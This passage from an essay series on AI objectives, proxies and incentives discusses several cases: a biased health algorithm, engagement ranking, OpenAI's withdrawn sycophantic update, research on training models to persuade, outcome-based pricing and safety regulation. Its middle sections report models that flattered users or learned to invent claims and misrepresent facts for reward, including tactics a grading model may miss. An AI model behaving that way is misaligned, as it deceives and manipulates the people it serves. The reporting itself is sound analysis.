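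Spending was an attractive proxy for patients' needs. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the research on the algorithm, told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that spending summarises those needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. It also correlates strongly and positively with need, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

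*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

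Better prediction would not have solved this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, it will leave out the second patient even if its predictions are perfect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that such models predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a routine accuracy check would not have caught the problem either.

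The type of gap depends on whose aims count. Omar reports in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm as accurate for its original purpose and called on its customers to make sure that underserved people received care. By that standard, the system did what its maker intended. For a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients, the system had a direct alignment problem. A hospital that mainly wanted to cut spending got something close to its goal, and patients bore the harm.

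Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new target reduced bias by 84 per cent, according to HealthExec. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or show that it had no problem, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

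The better proxy was probably cheap, because all three targets the researchers had compared could come from records that health systems already kept. REFORMS lists these targets as total cost, avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in a year. It therefore looks more like the maker failed to compare proxies than deliberately saved money. Comparing them need not be expensive either. The later study of biased health data tested its detection method on the same problem with 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available.

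*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the manufacturer's own check makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to that centre, and Obermeyer (2024) described to the US Senate a family of such algorithms in public and private use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study which patient characteristics the prediction should include. The choice matters because a characteristic can help predict spending while revealing little about illness.

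### Ranking by engagement

Social media platforms choose most of the posts they show by predicting what each user will click, share or watch. Records of these actions cost almost nothing to collect, while surveys about what people want to see reach only a small fraction of users. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

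In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more under the engagement ranking.

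| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a weak but real guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, selecting for engagement gave users tweets they liked less.

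Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore serve users better than ranking by engagement while giving them a more one-sided view of politics, which affects everyone else. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this.

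The re-ranking had few tweets to work with, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also captured only a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changes attitudes for long. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation when they switched users to a chronological feed.

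*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested rankings that no platform offered. The researchers recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. For up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

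Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the long-term American trend. The broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time these users spent there, so the platform could have reduced polarisation slightly without losing any of that time.

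Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from the ranking that added news and from one that showed posts challenging stereotypes of each party. A change can be good for people as citizens but mildly unpleasant for them as users, and combining the two effects in a single u requires weighing one against the other.

Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, only three of which changed significantly, so the effect on it needs replication, though its size is similar to results from two earlier studies. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the extension didn't work on phones and people writing posts had no reason to write differently.

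### Commercial proxies that served users

Some evidence favours the platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven platforms and on public and leaked documents. It reports that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. A group that Twitter had kept on chronological ranking since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

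Facebook's chronological feed also had a 70 per cent higher share of posts from untrustworthy sources than its normal feed. But the normal ranking used measures of quality as well as engagement, so this result doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone would have kept those posts out.

Platforms add quality measures partly because they increase use in the long run. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the long run. YouTube later demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality measures for a random group of users. Most importantly, it stopped demoting clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month the group was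 seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

In these cases the second gap was narrower than the early numbers suggested, because the company's long-term interest was closer to its users' interest. A company has to wait to find this out. Suppose a change reduces viewing time by 0.5 per cent for two months and then raises it to 0.25 per cent above its original level. The gain takes until the end of the sixth month to make up for the loss. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and such a test would show only the loss.

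Users seldom correct the ranking themselves. On most platforms, at most a few per cent use the controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. The principal's choice therefore determines what most people see.

Retention is also an imperfect proxy for public utility. People may return every day to something they wish they used less, and a loyal audience can harm others. Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes in ranking rarely move broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company optimising these measures directly would need very large experiments to tell whether it was succeeding.

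### An update that users liked

The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed a short test of this kind. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account, describes the launch decision. Candidate models go through automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test on a small number of users. For this update, the automated evaluations looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than its expert testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

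Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback served as a reward in training and also counted in the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test of approval, so the A/B test gave little independent evidence about the training reward. The expert testers judged the model in a different way, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number alone would justify.

Besides complimenting users, the new version, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a few days of slightly worse advice reached many people.

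This was mainly a failure of direct alignment, since OpenAI did not want the behaviour and removed it within days. It also raises doubts about closing the second gap by letting the public vote, because the ratings came from users, and what they approved of in the moment was a poor guide to what served them over time.

OpenAI mainly changed how it approves launches rather than giving up thumbs-up data, which it still described as often useful. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. Such a veto adds a cost that thumbs-up data seemed to avoid, because experts must spend time with each new model and the company must sometimes delay a version that users like.

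### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI's users rated answers that were meant to help them. In sales and politics, the principal wants to change what the audience does, and its interests can conflict with the audience's from the start. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users.

For each task, the model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote competing messages about it. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The first training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results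 for the second method, with the win rate measured against the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
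| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in most cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the election messages and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. The clear exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less false information. Qwen gained its principal almost nothing in sales and still misled customers more often.

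The best-known figures from the study are relative increases, which make small numbers look large. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, for example, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from training Llama with two different methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

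The sales results suggest that most of the commercial gain did not depend on deception. In 1,000 contests, the trained Llama model won 59 more than an even split, while its misleading pitches rose by about three. If the seller discarded all 26 misleading pitches and lost those contests, it would still win about 533 of 1,000. A filter would therefore cost this principal little if it could detect the false claims. Without a filter, if each extra sale earns $20, the training pays for itself unless each additional misleading pitch costs the firm more than about $370 in refunds, fines and lost reputation. American law forbids deceptive sales practices, but a firm that rarely gets caught may expect to pay less than $370 per pitch.

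El and Zou checked the sales result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but not that the false claims were the reason. The trained models also competed against untrained copies, so much of their advantage could disappear if rivals trained their models too.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applied much stronger pressure and found a larger effect. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

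After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model's average shift in jurors' belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 when the jurors began at a 10 per cent chance of conviction. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The tendency to invent claims carried over to tasks on which the models had not trained, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in belief included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror, but also honest ones such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could settle on whichever were easiest to find. The models also became worse at recognising that claims they had made up were false. Extra training made them almost perfect at this, but while the reward still favoured false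 claims, they went on using misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic, so a tactic had to raise the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. They also gave the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics.

| Training with the penalty | Change in bad tactics | Change in belief shift |
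|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | −57% | +27% |
| 8 billion parameters | −55% | +26% |
| 4 billion, after honest examples from a stronger model | −72% | +31% |
| 8 billion, after honest examples from a stronger model | −61% | +49% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same model applied the penalty in training and counted the bad tactics afterwards. A system can learn to use bad tactics that a particular model doesn't detect, as well as to use fewer of them. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

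The principal also gave up much more for honesty here than it would by using the filter in the sales example. Without the penalty, and with a simpler prompt, training had raised the shift in belief by about 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger one. Almost every case then contained a false claim, so the principal had few honest successes to rely on. A principal who earns money only from persuasion would lose money by adding the penalty, even if the public gained more than the principal lost.

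## Payments and rules that change the principal's choice

When a better objective is worth more to the public than it costs the principal, the public, or a government acting for it, could pay the principal to choose it. *An economic model for AI governance* represents such payments with a transfer schedule t, which gives the amount the public pays the principal for each realised outcome. The public's problem is to

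choose t to maximise E[u(x) − t(x) | x̂],

given that the principal then chooses x̂ to maximise E[t(x) | x̂] − c(x̂).

The public wants the outcome worth most to it after it has paid, but it can't choose the objective. It can only set the payments, and the principal then picks whichever objective earns the most under them. Economists call this the incentive constraint. They usually add a participation constraint, which requires that the principal expect to do at least as well as it would by walking away. The series leaves this out when the public sets the payments, but includes a similar one for the public when the principal sets them, because the public can then refuse a bad deal.

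If several firms supply the system, each has to be willing to take part. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), which studies billing for hidden reasoning, treats the model developer and the cloud company as separate parties that each make this decision. Suppose a customer pays $1 for work that costs the developer 40 cents and the cloud company 30 cents. The payment covers the total cost, but the deal still fails if the cloud company receives only 25 cents.

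### Buying a better objective

The earlier cost comparison had three objectives, A, B and C, and C was the most expensive to train. At 20 million requests, the principal's profits and some invented values for the public are as follows.

| Objective | Principal's profit | Public value per request | Total public value | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16m | $0.20 | $4m | $20m |
| B | $15m | $0.80 | $16m | $31m |
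| C | $0 | $1.90 | $38m | $38m |

The principal already has revenue here, so any payment from the public comes on top of it. Without a payment, the principal picks A. If the public pays just over $1m, the principal picks B instead, which raises the public's value by $12m, a net gain of about $11m. If the public pays just over $16m, the principal picks C, which raises the public's value by $34m, a net gain of about $18m. The public should therefore pay for C, although it costs 16 times as much as B.

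The payment has to depend on the result. If the public gave the principal $16m no matter what it built, A would still be the most profitable choice.

A simpler schedule would pay the principal a fixed share of the public's value. Getting the principal to choose C takes a share of just over 68 per cent, which costs about $25.9m and leaves the public with $12.1m. Getting it to choose B takes just over 8 per cent and leaves the public with $14.7m, so under a fixed share the public should settle for B. C becomes more expensive to secure because the share also raises the principal's return from B, which its return from C must exceed.

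The right payment also depends on demand. At 40 million requests, the principal picks B without a payment, and $6m is enough to make it pick C. Above 53.3 million, it picks C anyway and any payment is wasted. The principal probably has a better demand forecast than the payer, and it gains by making C look less profitable than it is.

### Paying on a measure

So far the public has paid for the outcome itself. Suppose instead that it can pay only if a system reaches a certain score, which C does and A and B do not. The principal could then build a fourth system, D, by tuning A to reach that score. D earns $13m before any payment and is worth only $2m to the public.

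With a bonus of $16m, D brings the principal $29m and C brings it $16m. The principal builds D, and the public pays $16m for something worth $2m, when it could have had $4m of value without paying anything. A larger bonus doesn't change the choice, because it adds the same amount to D and C.

A large enough bonus can still work if D reaches the score only some of the time. If D's chance of reaching it is q, the bonus must exceed both the original $16m and $13m/(1 − q). That means more than $16.25m when q is 20 per cent, and more than $26m when q is 50 per cent. Above about 62 per cent, the bonus would cost more than the $34m that C adds, so the public would do better to pay nothing until it has a better measure.

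### Payment by result

Businesses that buy AI services face the same problem on a smaller scale. The buyer takes the public's place in the formula, and the provider is the principal because it chooses what the system optimises. (Contract theorists usually call the buyer the principal and the provider the agent.)

A provider paid by the token can earn more by making its answers longer or by overstating their length. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a buyer can't tell whether the provider has reported the true number of tokens. In its example, a provider that reported five tokens for the four-token answer "Tangier, Morocco" would raise the bill by a quarter. The paper's solution relies on a trusted auditor with access to the model's token probabilities.

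Payment by result removes both temptations because the provider bears the cost of every token. In June 2026 Salesforce launched a customer service agent for which it charges only when the agent resolves an issue by itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* (2026). OpenAI has also begun letting some major customers pay only for completed tasks, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

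Surveys differ on how common outcome-based pricing is and how many buyers want it. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that, in a survey of 830 enterprise software decision-makers from the first half of 2026, 18.7 per cent used outcome-based pricing and 17.1 per cent paid per user. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey of companies that build AI products, in which the share using outcome-based pricing rose from 18 to 23 per cent in six months. But Activant Capital, an investment firm, cites a poll in which only 7 per cent of enterprises preferred it. Buyers may dislike outcome-based pricing because they can't predict the bill.

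Providers also define a result differently. CX Foundation (2026) lists these measures and prices for customer service agents.

| Agent | What counts as a resolution | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fin (Intercom) | Customer confirms, or leaves without going to a human within 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | No repeat contact within 72 hours | $1.50 |
| Crescendo | Ticket closed and satisfaction rose during the conversation | $1.50 (typical) |
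| Salesforce Help Agent | Customer says the case was resolved | $2.00 |

All four are proxies for a solved problem. Under Intercom's rules, which Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company charges for a resolution when a frustrated customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. But Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person.

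Suppose that in 100 conversations Fin solves 40 problems, 20 customers give up silently and 40 ask for a person. The buyer pays for the 60 conversations in which nobody asked for a person. That comes to $59.40, or about $1.49 per solved problem. If Fin could get ten of the customers who wanted a person to give up instead, Intercom would earn another $9.90 without solving anything. A measure that requires customers to confirm that their problem was solved can undercount solved problems. If only half of the satisfied customers confirm, a provider that charges $2 per confirmed solution earns $40 for the same work and has a reason to pester customers to confirm.

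Fin also screens sales prospects. Intercom charges $9.99 for each one that meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one that doesn't. The buyer writes the criteria but Fin applies them, so Intercom earns $9 more whenever Fin passes a doubtful case. According to *Teaming Up with AI*, Amazon's guidance suggests paying a recruitment agent one fee for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. A hire is closer to what an employer wants than a screened candidate, but it still comes before anyone knows how well the person will do the job.

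Payment by result shifts risk to the provider. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom set the price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. It initially lost 22 cents on each, though the product later became profitable.

Even with a perfect measure, the provider may still invest too little in quality because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an upgrade costs Intercom 10 cents per conversation. At $0.99 per resolution, Intercom recovers that cost only if the upgrade raises the resolution rate by more than 10 percentage points. If each resolution saves the buyer $5 in staff time, the two firms together gain from any increase above 2 points, but Intercom receives only a fifth of that saving.

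### How large a share to pay

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out the best share for the buyer to offer when the provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens it spends on reasoning. The buyer sees only the quality of the result and pays a share α of its value. With x tokens, quality is

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the model's highest possible accuracy and k is how quickly it gets there. If c is the cost of a token relative to the value of a point of accuracy, the provider does no work unless α is above

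τ = c/(Mk).

Above that level, it spends enough tokens to reach a quality of M(1 − τ/α). The buyer keeps (1 − α) of the value, and this amount is highest when α = √τ. If τ is 0.04, for example, the buyer should offer 20 per cent and will get 80 per cent of the model's best accuracy. Offering more would improve the answers, but not by enough to cover the extra payment.

This changes when the provider can switch to a better model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to several small open models, including Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set the larger model's token cost at four times the smaller one's.

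| Share offered | Model the provider picks | Accuracy | Value the buyer keeps, in accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1 billion | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | 1 billion | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | 3 billion | 71% | 44 |

A buyer who raised the share in small steps from 14 per cent would see its return fall from 37 to 30 and might well give up just before the provider switched. The best contract is hard to find by gradual adjustment because the buyer's return jumps only when the provider switches.

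The researchers also trained a simple learning program to act as the provider, and it typically switched models within 10 to 15 per cent of the theoretical point. For the Llama pair it switched at 41 per cent instead of 37, so a buyer who offered exactly the calculated share would have paid more and still got the small model. Offering a few extra points would reduce that risk at little cost. These tests show that a program can learn roughly what the theory recommends, but not how often real providers face such a choice, because the researchers set the token costs themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a switch.

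### Paying for a closer look

Sreenivas and Larson's main model assumes that the buyer can check quality for free. In practice, a cheap check may not distinguish well between models, which makes the contract expensive. Suppose a cheap model costs the provider 1 cent an answer and passes the buyer's check half the time, while a good one costs 6 cents and passes 75 per cent of the time. If the buyer pays b cents per pass, the provider uses the good model only when

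0.75b − 6 ≥ 0.5b − 1.

So b must be at least 20 cents, and the buyer pays 15 cents on average for an answer that costs 6. A more accurate check that passes the cheap model 20 per cent of the time and the good one 90 per cent would reduce the average payment to 6.4 cents, so it is worth buying if it costs less than about 8.6 cents an answer.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the buyer pay for a more accurate inspection only when a cheap first signal warrants it. The contract lists the signals that lead to an inspection, the payment if there is none, and the payment for each inspection result. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer can't fine the provider for a bad answer.

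They tested this on data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, with a provider that could secretly use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. An inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and cost as much as a human judgement. A favourable result was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected every short answer and paid 47 cents for it if the comparison was favourable. These payments were enough to make the provider use GPT-4o and left the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the best contract without this flexibility.

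Inspecting the short answers makes sense because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer ones than GPT-4o, so a short answer that beat the reference was good evidence of the better model. But the calculation assumes that the provider chooses only the model. A provider could also tell the cheapest model to write at least 250 characters and collect 3 cents for answers that nobody inspects, so length stops being a reasonable signal of the model once payment depends on it.

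Test results are harder to fake. In a second study, Saig and colleagues used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models, with two initial tests and eight more available at a price. When tests were cheap, the principal ran the extra tests under the best contract after the code had passed both initial tests. At higher prices, the principal ran them only after the code had failed both, and at the highest prices never ran them. A good model rarely fails both tests, which is probably why checking failures costs less. When the researchers varied the number of tests, three initial tests and 17 extra ones worked best.

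Random inspection could in theory cost even less. The buyer can inspect one answer in a thousand and pay a bonus a thousand times as large, then make inspections rarer and bonuses larger without limit. Inspection costs shrink towards zero, so there is no best contract, but few buyers could afford the bonus and few providers would accept the gamble. Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract does exist if the buyer cannot commit to how often it inspects, or if an inspection cannot raise the payment. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction.

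Sometimes no contract is worth having. For example, if a good answer is worth $2 and costs $1 to produce, and telling it apart from a worthless one requires a $1 inspection, the inspection costs as much as the $1 gain.

Buyers also need enough bargaining power to get payment by result. *Teaming Up with AI* suggests that payment for computing may remain standard if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few providers dominate and charge high prices, only large customers may be able to negotiate payment by result. Alternatively, this kind of payment may spread because customers like it.

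### Fines, damages and minimum standards

A transfer schedule can also take money from the principal. In the three-objective example, fines of just over $16m for choosing A and just over $15m for choosing B would make C the principal's best choice at no cost to the public, but the principal would make no profit. If it could earn even a little elsewhere, it would close the service, and the public would lose the $4m of value it used to get from A.

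A minimum standard works like a fine too large for anyone to choose to pay. If the law required at least $0.50 of public value per request, the principal would have to drop A and would switch to B. The switch would cost the principal $1m and give the public another $12m of value. A requirement of $1.00 would rule out B as well. If demand were then 18 million requests instead of 20 million, C would lose $3m and the principal would withdraw. A stricter standard can therefore leave the public with less value than a moderate one would. Taxes and subsidies on computing power change c instead of t.

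Liability makes the principal pay after harm occurs, so the public doesn't need to decide in advance which objectives are acceptable. Its effect depends on how often victims win. For the sales model trained by El and Zou, training was profitable unless each additional misleading pitch cost the firm more than about $370. If one misled customer in 20 wins damages, the award has to exceed about $7,400 to change the firm's decision.

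Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed its assets. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage, and the firm that runs it is worth $50 million. The expected damage is $1 million, but the firm expects to pay only $50,000, so it will spend no more than that on removing the risk. A minimum standard avoids this problem because it applies before any harm occurs, but the regulator must be able to measure safety.

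### How a weak standard can lower safety

Many AI products are built by two firms, one that develops a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard imposed only on the second firm can make the product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer brings the product to safety level β₀ and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Revenue equals β₁, and the firms share it. The developer's cost is β₀² and the specialist's is (β₁ − β₀)², so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

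Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The specialist must meet this minimum even if the developer contributes nothing. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety and collects 0.20, half of the smaller revenue, which is more than the 0.188 it earned before. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit, and safety falls to 0.40.

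The same formulas give the outcomes of other rules, if the firms keep splitting revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
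| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter when it is just above 0.375. A standard of 0.50 or higher can't lower the safety of a product that reaches the market. The range of standards that lower safety is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

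In the full model, the two firms bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that a standard of 0.49 raises the developer's share to about 88 per cent. The developer then contributes half of the safety, because the specialist would otherwise pull out, but the product's safety still reaches only 0.49.

They prove that, with quadratic costs, some weak standard backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also added performance as a second attribute and simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares. Standards just below the unregulated level of safety again backfired if they applied mainly to the specialist. The result holds only if the developer would invest in safety without regulation, because otherwise it has no investment to cut in response to a standard on the specialist.

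Regulating both firms can leave each better off than having no rule, as the last row of the table shows. An agreement alone can't achieve this. If the developer invested 0.50 because it relied on the specialist's promise, the specialist would maximise its own profit by adding only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. A rule that binds both makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

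A regulator that knows only that a proposed standard is easy to meet can't tell whether the standard is harmless or harmful. It would need to know how safe products would be without the rule, and then either set the standard at or above that level or apply one to the developer as well. In the model, the regulator measures safety exactly. If it tests a proxy instead, both firms can meet the standard in whatever way is cheapest, as the principal in the earlier example did by building D to reach the public's score.

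## Competition between principals and the price of computing power

When several principals build similar systems, each one's benefit also depends on the others' choices. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, the fourth part of the blog series, describes two reasons for this. If any firm's system can cause a disaster that hurts the whole industry, a firm that makes its own system safer also protects its rivals, but earns nothing for protecting them. If the firms compete for the same prize, a firm that improves its performance takes part of that prize from the others. Each firm therefore invests less in safety and more in performance than would maximise the firms' combined profit, even without counting effects on the public.

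### A step that each firm takes and both regret

In the series' example, each of two firms can take a step that triples its payoff but creates an independent 50% chance that both firms get nothing. Each cell below gives the first firm's expected payoff, then the second's.

| | Second firm stays safe | Second firm takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| First firm takes the step | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

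If only one firm takes the step, it has a one-half chance of getting 3, for an expected payoff of 1.5, while its rival has a one-half chance of getting 1, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If both take it, they avoid disaster only a quarter of the time, so each expects 0.75. Taking the step therefore raises a firm's expected payoff whatever its rival does, from 1 to 1.5 if the rival doesn't take it and from 0.5 to 0.75 if the rival does. Both firms take it and expect less than if neither had, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

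More rivals make such traps more common. Suppose a step multiplies a firm's payoff by m and leaves a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. A firm gains from the step if m is above 1/0.9, or 1.11. If two firms take it, both end up worse off than if neither had when m is below 1/0.9², or 1.23. With five firms, all end up worse off when m is below 1/0.9⁵, or 1.69.

In the two-firm example, taking the step gains a firm 0.5 if its rival is safe but only 0.25 if its rival has already taken it. A fine of more than 0.5 would therefore stop both firms, while a fine between 0.25 and 0.5 would stop only one. The series suggests that regulators could instead enforce an agreement to stay safe, which both firms would prefer to the outcome they reach on their own.

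### Shared danger and the prize for speed

The step in that example harms the rival only through the risk of disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a prize and estimates how much the prize and the shared risk each contribute to the racing. In the model, three AI labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. The race runs from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that go faster have learned less about safety by the time they reach each level, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

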